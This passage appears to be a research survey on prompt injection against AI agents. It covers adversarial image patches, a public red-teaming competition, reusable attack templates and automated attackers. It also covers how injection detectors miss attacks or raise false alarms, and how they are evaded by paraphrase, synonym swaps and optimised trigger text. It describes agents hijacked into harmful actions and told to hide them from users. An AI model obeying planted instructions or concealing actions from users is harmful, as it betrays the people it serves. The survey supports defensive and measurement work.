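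A month later, Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, showed how much a better attack can narrow such a gap. They tested agents that shop or make bookings online. The attacker controls one product photo or profile picture and tries to make the agent click on that item. The best earlier attack got the browser to carry out that click 17.4% of the time on average, while their patches did so 91.9% of the time.

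Han and colleagues made two main changes. The agents refer to items on a page by labels, which change when the items appear in a different order. The best earlier attack always aimed for the same label, which might then belong to another item. First, they varied the page during training and rewarded whichever label belonged to the attacker's picture. Second, they analysed the agents' code to find which words of the model's reply reach the browser, and rewarded only those. This shortened the target from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 on average and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

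The patches' success rate fell by at most about eight percentage points on new page arrangements. They worked 81–94% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5–23.8% on models from other families. They may have transferred to related models, when Aichberger and colleagues' patch did not, because making a model choose one label is much simpler than making it output an exact 33-token program. The goal is still fixed, because the patch can only make the agent choose the attacker's item.

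The 91.9% and 20.3% figures are not directly comparable. Clicking on a different product is closer to what the user asked for than copying a private key is, and Han and colleagues used only tasks that the agents completed correctly without an attack. Liu and colleagues already rewarded only the command text, so shortening the target might not help them much. Varying the patch's position and the page's rendering during training seems more promising, since their patches were very sensitive to both.

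Cleaning the images gave limited protection against Han and colleagues' patches. JPEG compression lowered the success rate to 75.2% and blurring to 82.5%. Strong random noise lowered it to 45.7%, but also cut the agents' accuracy on normal tasks from 100% to 58.5%. The team had not optimised the patches to survive these changes, so an adaptive attacker might do better. WebGuard, a tool that rates the risk of each action before the agent takes it, did not change the success rate, probably because clicking on a product is normal for a shopping agent.

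## Hand-written templates in a public attack competition

The image patches came from long searches that needed a model's weights, but people can also write a carrier by hand in ordinary prose. The best evidence of how widely such carriers work comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants typed attacks into a web page and read what the agent did, with no access to gradients.

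Some of the best attackers in such contests have no technical training. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But most of the targets then were chatbots, and Gray Swan's chief executive says that attacking agents takes more expertise.

### Two judges and 41 scenarios

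Each scenario gave the agent a harmless user task and left a gap for the attacker's text in something the agent would read. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as shopping or healthcare software, 15 took place in code repositories, and eight had the agent operate a graphical interface through screenshots. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker, who controls part of a marketing email, tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

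In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. The passing threshold was 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they would have been much higher without the second judge. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the second judge. For Opus, only 23.7% passed, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. An attacker who wants money moved, and doesn't mind if the user finds out a minute later, would care more about those higher rates.

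It is easy to include an instruction to hide the attack in a carrier, because the instruction can stay the same whatever the action is. Participants included one in about 44% of their attempts.

The rates work out to about 200 attempts per success on Opus and about 12 on Gemini, which is a rough measure of the effort involved. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and Opus in 13.

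### Sixty-three versions of one attack

To find carriers that people had reused, Dziemian and colleagues looked for successful attacks that differed by only a sentence or a few words. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They linked two attacks, with embeddings a and b, if

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} > 0.8$$

This is the normalised inner product that the image researchers used to compare perturbations. Attacks joined by a chain of links formed a cluster. Five clusters covered at least three scenarios, the threshold for counting as universal.

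| Carrier, in general terms | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake simulation frame | 21 | 9 | 63 | 0.920 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 0.829 |
| Formatted list of high-priority rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 0.833 |
| Invented modes of behaviour | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary content that turns into commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 0.845 |

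The largest cluster is good evidence that a hand-written carrier can be retargeted, because the text stayed nearly the same even when the payload changed for another scenario.

The evidence that the carrier works reliably is weaker. The 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and 9 models. The clusters also contain only successes, so we don't know how often the same frame failed. "Worked on 9 models" means that at least one version succeeded on each model, which is much easier to achieve than one version succeeding on all nine.

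The five clusters contain 117 attacks, less than 5% of the successful attacks in the analysis, so most successes did not come from a template that the method identified as universal. The method may miss some universal templates because it compares whole attacks. A new payload hardly changes the embedding when the carrier is long, but it could push the similarity below 0.8 when the carrier is one short sentence.

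Each of the first four clusters came from a single participant. So the 63 attacks are one person's adaptations of a single template, not independent discoveries. That participant put in the effort M once and then only had to write payloads. A defender who recognised that one frame could have stopped successful attacks in 21 scenarios. The fifth cluster came from nine participants, who may have written similar text because they knew the same published tricks.

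Dziemian and colleagues take the spread across model families as a sign of weaknesses in how developers train models to follow instructions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* more cautiously describes shared weaknesses as a potential explanation.

### Attacks that broke the strongest model

The team also tested whether attacks worked on other models. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. Each attack kept its scenario and payload, so this test measures transfer between models, not retargeting.

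| Model the attacks had broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The attacks succeeded most often on Qwen3 VL, an open model, where 53% of all attacks worked. None of the 276 attacks that had originally broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If each had a 1% chance of working on Opus, we would expect two or three successes, so the true rate is probably about 1% or lower.

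About 67 of the attacks, or 2.5%, worked on Opus. At least 22 of those were reruns of attacks that had already broken it, so the success rate was below 2% for attacks that had broken only some other model.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit something more fundamental, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. This is plausible, but the choice of scenarios could produce part of the same pattern. Participants broke Opus in only about a third of scenarios, probably the easiest ones to attack, so the 44 attacks on Opus may do well on other models partly because they come from easy scenarios. The attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro come from every scenario. Comparing attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario would separate the two explanations.

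The attackers' skill may also matter. About 50 participants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, so a handful of people may have written most of the 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so an attack that finally broke Opus may have first worked elsewhere.

Even so, the hand-written attacks transferred between model families far better than Hofer and colleagues' GCG strings, which mostly failed on models from other developers. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that 15–50% of the hand-written attacks from an earlier Gray Swan competition also worked on other models. Readable prose may work on more models because they all learned from similar text. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since the GCG strings came from one small open model, while the participants practised on the commercial models themselves.

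These results suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses is better off practising on the strongest one available. Finding an attack that works there takes many more attempts, but the attack is then likely to work on more models.

### What the participants knew

The participants had advantages that a criminal would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including its arguments. Payloads therefore took little effort to write. A real attacker might first have to find a particular email's identifier or a tool's name, so w would be higher. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, and most models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a test of Kimi K2 in both modes, 30% of the attacks worked with reasoning and 35% without.

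Attacks can turn out differently when attackers see almost nothing of how the target responds. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which anyone could email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so most attackers got no feedback to learn from.

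Several other things made this assistant hard to attack. Its instructions named the secret file and prohibited revealing it, whereas the competition's harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. For part of the experiment, it read emails in batches, where a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest. We therefore can't tell from the zero result how much the lack of feedback mattered.

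The competition counted an attack as successful after it worked once, which doesn't show that the attack works reliably. Many attacks failed when the team reran them on the same model they had broken, though for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked a second time. Someone who tries hundreds of variants will sometimes succeed by luck, and a criminal who sends the lucky variant to thousands of people should expect a lower success rate than the first result suggested. The effect on the transfer figures is harder to judge, since a rerun can also succeed by luck.

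### Later rounds

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Gray Swan launched a much larger round, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, on 20 October 2026. Kahn reported that it had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. The round's results do not seem to be public yet.

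The most recent figures come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reported that it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 broadly applicable attacks, and that it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from July 2026. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed:

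| Attempts allowed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fifteen | 20.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |

The best model from any other developer was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

Opus 5 resisted the benchmark's attacks better than Opus 4.8 did, but these figures don't measure how much models have improved since the competition. Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate of 0.5% matches Opus 4.5's rate in the competition, but the two aren't directly comparable because the benchmark reuses stored attacks, while people in a competition respond to what the model does. Gray Swan also gave each developer the successful attacks on its own models and on open ones to help improve robustness, so newer models may have been trained on attacks similar to the benchmark's. The new competition should better show how these models handle carriers nobody has collected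 before.

### Reusing a strategy instead of a string

An attacker can also keep the idea behind a carrier and write new text each time. To see which ideas worked, Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, such as faking an error message or claiming to be an administrator. On average, an attempt combined four strategies.

Knowing which strategy an attempt used did little to predict whether it would succeed. Twenty-four of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, close to the average of 3.2% for all attempts. Attempts that presented the situation as a simulation, a game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, even though the most widely reused template was of this kind. That template's wording or structure must have had something that most others of its kind lacked. The best strategies also differed between tool use, coding and computer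 use, and only one was among the top three in more than one of these settings.

A strategy can still be worth reusing if it comes with notes on how and when to apply it. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) described PIMiner, a system of language models that keeps such notes. It starts with an empty strategy library. For each new target, one model picks up to three relevant strategies, another writes an attack and revises it over at most ten attempts, and a third uses the successes and failures to update the library. Each entry lists the models and tasks the strategy suits and the conditions in which it fails.

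PIMiner built its library on four models, using 20 of the competition's scenarios and 20 tasks from AgentDojo. Within ten attempts, it broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76.2% of the other 21 competition scenarios and GPT-5.1 in 61.9%, although it had not been trained on either model. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted again, and PIMiner broke it in only one scenario.

These rates include the effect of a strong attacking model that learns as it goes, so they don't show what the library itself adds. A better test was to add the library to PAIR, a simpler method in which a single model keeps rewriting an attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacking model and GPT-4o-mini as the target, the success rate rose from 14% to 52%, or from 3 scenarios to 11. Claude models had written the library, so its contents helped an attacking model from a different developer.

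This supports the view that attackers can reuse a strategy without reusing its exact text. But each entry also includes a general template and examples of past attacks, and PIMiner may have copied useful phrases from them. Testing PIMiner with only the description of each strategy would show how much the strategies help without that wording.

Wang and colleagues also report that PIMiner succeeded on its first attempt in 28.6% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.0% for the human participants. This comparison overstates PIMiner's advantage, because PIMiner had already practised on Sonnet 4.5, while the human figure includes every failed experiment by beginners.

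A few details can decide whether an attack works, even when the strategy stays the same. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a ten-round contest in which the agent played a conference official deciding whether to accept a weak paper. A bare claim that the criteria had changed failed, but the same claim worked once the attacker added a believable reason and attributed it to a suitable committee. A carrier like this can be retargeted, but the attacker has to fit it to each new setting, which adds to w.

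If many attack strings use the same strategy, a large collection of attacks may be less varied than its size suggests. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH tested this by running two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had been trained on.

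The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They attribute this at least partly to repetition, since an automated attacker that finds a working trick tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

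Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the retrained models in AgentDojo. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so this training may explain the improvement as much as the more varied attacks do.

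## Detectors and filters built from known attacks

The PIPETTE experiment used collected attacks to retrain the agent's own model. Putting a detector in front of the model takes fewer resources than retraining it. Most detectors are also built from known attacks. How well they detect a modular attack depends on which part of it they match.

### What a filter can match

A filter can match an attack's whole string, which blocks copies of reported attacks. It can match the payload, such as any planted text about forwarding invoices, or the carrier, such as the fake simulation frame that one competitor reused in 21 scenarios. It can also look for a property that many carriers share, as *DataSentinel* does when it tests whether a text hijacks a second model.

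Take an attacker with 20 carriers and 50 payloads, where every carrier works with every payload. That makes 1,000 different strings.

| What the defender blocks | Strings stopped | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 observed strings | 100 | 10% |
| One payload | 20 | 2% |
| One carrier | 50 | 5% |
| A property of all 20 carriers | 1,000 | 100% |

An attacker who has only one carrier has 50 strings, and blocking that carrier stops all of them.

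The defender can learn much more from the 100 observed strings than the first row shows. If they are a random sample of the 1,000, there is about a 91% chance that they include all 20 carriers. A defender who can pick out the carriers will therefore probably stop all the attacks, compared with 10% for one who only stores the strings. The sample would also contain about 44 of the 50 payloads, so a payload filter would stop about 88% of the existing strings, but that success wouldn't last because new payloads are so easy to write.

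Reuse therefore defeats lists of strings and payloads, but it also makes the carrier easier to detect, because the carrier appears repeatedly. A defender facing 50 unrelated fixed attacks would have to find and block each one separately. So a modular attack with one carrier that is hard to replace is easier to stop than a set of unrelated fixed attacks.

The important comparison is then between M, the effort needed to produce a replacement carrier, and D, the burden on the defender of obtaining an example, identifying the part that stays constant, and losing any harmless text that the new rule blocks. Reuse is a bad strategy if M is high and the defender reacts quickly, but a good one if M is below D. M can be small, since a TAP carrier took Hofer and colleagues 2.4 hours and a second Neural Exec search produced a trigger that shared almost no tokens with the first.

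### Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

The early filters against GCG suffixes aimed at a shared property. Language models find such gibberish hard to predict, and perplexity measures how hard. For a text of T tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter blocks text whose perplexity is above a threshold, so it can catch a suffix that nobody has seen before.

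Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that GCG suffixes had extremely high perplexity, but false alarms on ordinary prompts were a serious problem. They reduced the false alarms by training a small classifier on both perplexity and length. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters alongside other simple defences, such as paraphrasing each prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, summarise their result as showing that no single approach gives robust protection across attack types. False alarms would probably be worse for an agent, because tool results often contain source code, tables and product numbers.

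Attackers responded with fluent text. AutoDAN, a method that Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues published in 2023, starts from readable jailbreaks and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and edits the best variants. The results stay readable, so perplexity filters usually let them through. The injections that TAP generates and the hand-written attacks in Gray Swan's competition are also ordinary prose.

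But the fluency that gets an attack past a perplexity filter can make it easier for other filters to recognise. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector that compares prompts by meaning. It caught all of the AutoDAN prompts in the test, because they differed in wording but kept asking the model to play the same unrestricted character. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, also caught all of them, but only 18% of the GCG prompts made for one model and 60% of those made for another.

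### What trained detectors respond to

Familiar carriers are easy to catch, even with simple rules. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the pattern-matching rules of an open-source filter, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, which often contained web addresses or account numbers. They caught only about 37% of attacks whose planted instruction looked like an ordinary request.

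A trained classifier might do better, because it can learn what an injection looks like in general. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this on three released detectors: one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's alarm threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then kept it fixed.

One experiment varied the instruction and its surroundings separately. Some instructions had harmful wording, while others only changed how the model should answer, for example by making it reply in code. Each was tested both alone and inside a document. The table shows the detectors' average scores, where 1 means certainly an attack.

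| Detector | Alarm threshold | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction planted in a document is an injection whatever its wording, so a detector that recognised injections should score the document columns highest. None did so consistently. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to the content of the payload. This fits the large Prompt Guard model well, since harmful wording raised its score and placing the instruction in a document made little difference. It doesn't fit ProtectAI's detector, which gave its highest score to harmlessly worded instructions. That detector seems to respond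 to instructions that stand out from their surroundings. It scored the same instruction 0.007 inside 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 inside 600 characters of meaningless padding.

These averages don't show how many attacks got through, because the thresholds are also close to zero. In a separate test, the detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of 150 planted instructions with harmless wording. On 60 scams and pieces of misinformation, ProtectAI's detector missed 65%, the large Prompt Guard model 22% and the small one 90%.

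Most of these planted instructions had no carrier. Biswas added each one to the end of a document. In another test, Biswas appended a sentence telling any classifier that the text was safe. It was meant to fool a Qwen model acting as the detector, whose miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. But the same sentence lowered the large Prompt Guard model's miss rate from 56% to 4% and ProtectAI's from 68% to 19%. Pushy wording like that in many hand-written carriers apparently triggers these classifiers.

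An attacker who expects such a filter may therefore do better with a less conspicuous carrier, or with none. This gives the attacker less control over the agent, as the *DataSentinel* tests showed, though 41–43% of Biswas's injections still succeeded on two small Qwen models.

ProtectAI's detector and the large Prompt Guard model missed 53–68% of the successful attacks, and the attacks they missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. Having a person review uncertain cases wouldn't help much, because the detectors usually gave the missed attacks scores below 0.01, which rated them as safe.

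### Unfamiliar datasets and attack types

Developers often report near-perfect results for their detectors, but these usually come from test examples that resemble the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of this resemblance using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and tested them in two ways. The usual method takes both training and test examples from every dataset. The stricter method trains the classifier on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out.

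With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's probability of ranking a random attack above a random harmless prompt fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. It therefore ranked about 1 pair in 11 wrongly on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1 in 250 on familiar ones. Across four models, the probability fell by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

It was also hard to predict which datasets would cause large drops in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in tool results, while the one built on a small Qwen model caught none.

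One likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can then label a text correctly by recognising its dataset's style, and Fomin found that a classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that looked like such shortcuts barely changed the results, so Fomin does not claim those features cause the gap.

Attack datasets often have their own templates, so testing a detector on a dataset left out of its training is roughly like testing it on new carriers. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the carriers, because the payloads and surrounding text also change.

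In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained DeBERTa-v3, a small open language model that many detectors build on, with synthetic prompts. The detector got 100% accuracy on a random test sample, where 70% of the prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set that included three types of attack missing from the training data: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages.

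The misses were concentrated in those types absent from the training data. In repeated runs, Akhi's detector caught every attack of the types it had trained on but only 18% of the encoded ones. ProtectAI's detector caught all of the encoded attacks but about 80% of the plain planted instructions. Neither more training examples of the same types nor a larger model consistently improved Akhi's detector.

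Human-written attacks from a public dataset were even harder to detect. Akhi's detector caught 22% of them and ProtectAI's caught 37%. A detector from the company deepset caught 98%, but it had been trained on other examples from the same dataset. It also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts in Akhi's test set, which makes its high detection rate much less useful.

### False alarms

A filter can stop every attack by blocking everything, so its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. Shire and Kim measured both for seven detectors. Their best detector, another version of DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 score of 0.988 on familiar data. F1 is high only when a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct.

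The same detector blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim took from public datasets, on topics such as security and system prompts. It also blocked 48% of 600 harmless prompts that they wrote to resemble attacks. Both sets are deliberately difficult, so an ordinary user would see far fewer false alarms. A security team that discusses attacks by email might see rates closer to these.

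Changing the alarm threshold did not solve the problem. Among thresholds that kept the detector's F1 score at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false alarm rate on the public prompts was 23%. Many of the blocked prompts scored close to 1, so a slightly higher threshold would still have blocked them.

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. The false alarm rate on the prompts they had written fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Changing the number of added examples made no clear difference. The detector seems to have learned the style of the new examples, just as other detectors learn the style of particular attacks.

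The detector flagged 59% of harmless prompts that contained explicit instructions, such as asking the model to play a character, and 25% of other harmless prompts. Many carriers use the same kinds of instruction, so a broader carrier filter is more likely to block users who write this way for ordinary reasons.

Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. If a share π of all texts are attacks, and the detector flags a share r of attacks and a share f of harmless texts, then the share of alarms that are correct is

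$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Shire and Kim's best detector flagged about 1.3% of ordinary harmless texts. When one text in ten was an attack, 89% of its alarms were correct. When one in a thousand was, only 7% were correct, so an email assistant that deleted whatever the detector flagged would lose about 13 harmless messages for each attack it stopped.

Other tests found similar trade-offs. In Biswas's tests, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, and the two Prompt Guard models flagged 19% and 13%. Fomin asked a Llama model to judge whether prompts were attacks, and the results depended heavily on the question's wording. One version caught 11% of planted instructions with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Another caught 93%, but flagged 19% of harmless prompts overall and 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

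### Learning from a few examples

The best evidence for filters is that they can learn a new kind of attack from few examples. Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split instructions (5% of the attacks of those types) to a detector's training data, then tested it on attacks built from introductions, encodings and other template parts that did not appear in those examples. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the detector caught every attack.

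About 74% of the test prompts were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 74%. This makes the starting figure less impressive than it looks, and the improvement larger. The improvement also suggests that a defender doesn't need an example of every carrier, because 24 attacks were enough to cover new templates of the same two types.

The detector had learned a crude rule, though. Akhi also tested it on encodings and ways of splitting text that were entirely new, using both malicious and harmless instructions:

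| Type of prompt | Correct before the 24 examples | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, encoded | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless, encoded | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Malicious, split | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless, split | 76.7% | 35.3% |

It now treated almost any encoded text as an attack. This may be acceptable for an assistant that rarely receives encoded text, but a coding agent receives it all the time. Akhi suggests adding harmless encoded and split examples to the training data, which might fix the problem but hasn't been tested.

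GuardrailAgent, Chang and colleagues' jailbreak detector, learns without retraining. It stores known jailbreaks and summaries of published attack methods, then uses a language model to compare each new prompt with them. A second check examines the target model's answer. If that check catches an attack that the comparison missed, the system adds the prompt to its store.

The system started with an empty store, and its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It learned fixed templates fastest and caught nearly all of them after a few examples. It did much worse on jailbreaks from TAP and PAIR, which rewrite the text for each request, and caught only 70–91% of them even with a full store.

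This difference supports the view that reusing a carrier makes it easier to detect. Each TAP jailbreak in this test was worded differently, but an attacker who put new payloads into one TAP carrier would repeat most of the text. GuardrailAgent would probably learn to detect that repeated text about as easily as any other fixed template.

The system can only learn from attacks that its second check catches. Chang and colleagues found that, among jailbreaks that had produced unsafe answers, the second check caught just 16% of those the first had missed. The second check might do worse with agents, since forwarding an email doesn't look like an unsafe answer. The first check also takes 6.8 seconds per prompt, so checking 30 web pages one after another would take over three minutes.

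### Attackers who test against the filter

Akhi, Fomin, and Shire and Kim did not test an attacker who changed the attacks in response to the detector, but Chang and colleagues did. They had a language model repeatedly replace words in jailbreaks with synonyms to make them less similar to the stored examples. More of the prompts got past the similarity search, but GuardrailAgent's overall detection rate stayed high and rose slightly, because another tool compares prompts with descriptions of attack methods.

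That is encouraging, but the attacker was only trying to beat the similarity search. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may also have weakened the patterns the other tool relies on, but weaker patterns should have lowered the detection rate. Perhaps the substitutions made the prompts sound more suspicious. An attacker who could see the system's final verdict would keep only the versions that passed both tools.

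A simpler filter did much worse in Munirathinam's tests. The filter, which is part of prompt-shield, compares text with about 80 known attacks using a method for matching DNA sequences, and treats words from the same synonym list as equivalent. It caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks, but none after Munirathinam replaced the key words with synonyms missing from the public list. Anyone with a thesaurus could do the same with little effort. Munirathinam did not check whether the reworded attacks still worked on a model.

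Biswas tested whether paraphrased injections could evade detectors and still work. For each of 91 injections, a language model wrote four paraphrases, and Biswas kept the one that the detector scored as safest. The large Prompt Guard model's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and ProtectAI's rose from 65% to 87%. But many of the paraphrases no longer worked. Only 15% of the attacks both got past Prompt Guard and worked on a small Qwen model, compared with 16% for ProtectAI's detector.

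Those rates are lower than the 23% and 29% that Biswas found for the original wording, using a larger set of attacks on the same Qwen model. So paraphrasing probably made the attack less effective overall, even though the detector missed almost all of the paraphrased attacks. The attacker was weak because it chose each paraphrase only by the detector's score. A better attacker would also test the paraphrases on a model, and would keep the original wording whenever it already got past the detector.

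Ben-Tov and Sharif showed in *TROPT* (June 2026) that the part of an attack that evades a filter can also be reused. They used GCG to find one short piece of text meant to make the large Prompt Guard 2 model label any injection as harmless. At each step, the search averaged its score over a small sample from 50 injections, for much the same reason that Neural Exec trains on many payloads. They then added the text to 1,953 injections that the search had not used, and the vast majority got past the classifier.

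An attacker could add such a trigger to a carrier and payload that already work. If the defender then blocked the trigger, the attacker would only have to replace it. Prompt Guard 2's weights are public, so the attacker can run the whole search in private and send nothing until it succeeds.

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured only the classifier's verdict, so the extra text might stop some of the injections from working on an agent. The classifier was also a fairly easy target, since it caught only 37% of attacks in Shire and Kim's main test. The trigger is a jumble of words and fragments, which a perplexity filter might flag. The attacker could make the search favor fluent text, but nobody has tested how much harder a trigger would then be to find.

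Combining different filters can raise M, because one change has to get past all of them. Munirathinam shortened 20 attacks to evade a detector of changes in writing style, which caught none of them. The full set of 34 detectors caught all 20, and 14 without its trained classifier. But the shortened attacks still contained obvious commands to ignore instructions, which made them easy for the other detectors to catch. The pattern rules and two of the newer detectors together caught 22 of 30 business documents with more natural planted instructions.

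D looks small for attacks that resemble known ones, since a couple of dozen examples can be enough to build a filter. M also looks small for anyone with a copy of the filter, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat four detectors in 2025. The attacker can also test a carrier before using it, whereas the defender usually sees it only afterwards.

Keeping the filter private would remove some of that advantage, because the attacker would have to test carriers on the live system. Prompt-shield could make such testing harder by counting each sender's messages that nearly set off an alarm and lowering the threshold for senders who have many. In one test with a starting threshold of 0.7, ten messages that scored 0.65 passed, and the filter then blocked an eleventh that scored only 0.63. However, an attacker could spread the tests over many accounts, and Munirathinam has not yet tried the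 feature against a real search for carriers.

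## Twelve defences retested, and what a robustness claim must cover

Few people who publish a defence also try hard to break it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 published defences, four of them detectors. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

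### Four ways to search for an attack

Every method in the study repeats the same loop: propose attacks, score them against the defended system, and use the best ones to improve the next proposals. The methods differ in where the proposals come from.

- Gradient search uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change, as GCG does. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and generally recommend the other methods.
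- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, so that it becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well.
- Genetic search has a language model rewrite the best attacks so far, without any change to that model's weights.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, and more than 500 took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the team chose the attack method they expected to work best. RPO and Circuit Breakers are designed to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten are designed to stop prompt injection.

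| Defence | How it works | Search | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside text | Genetic | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Genetic | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
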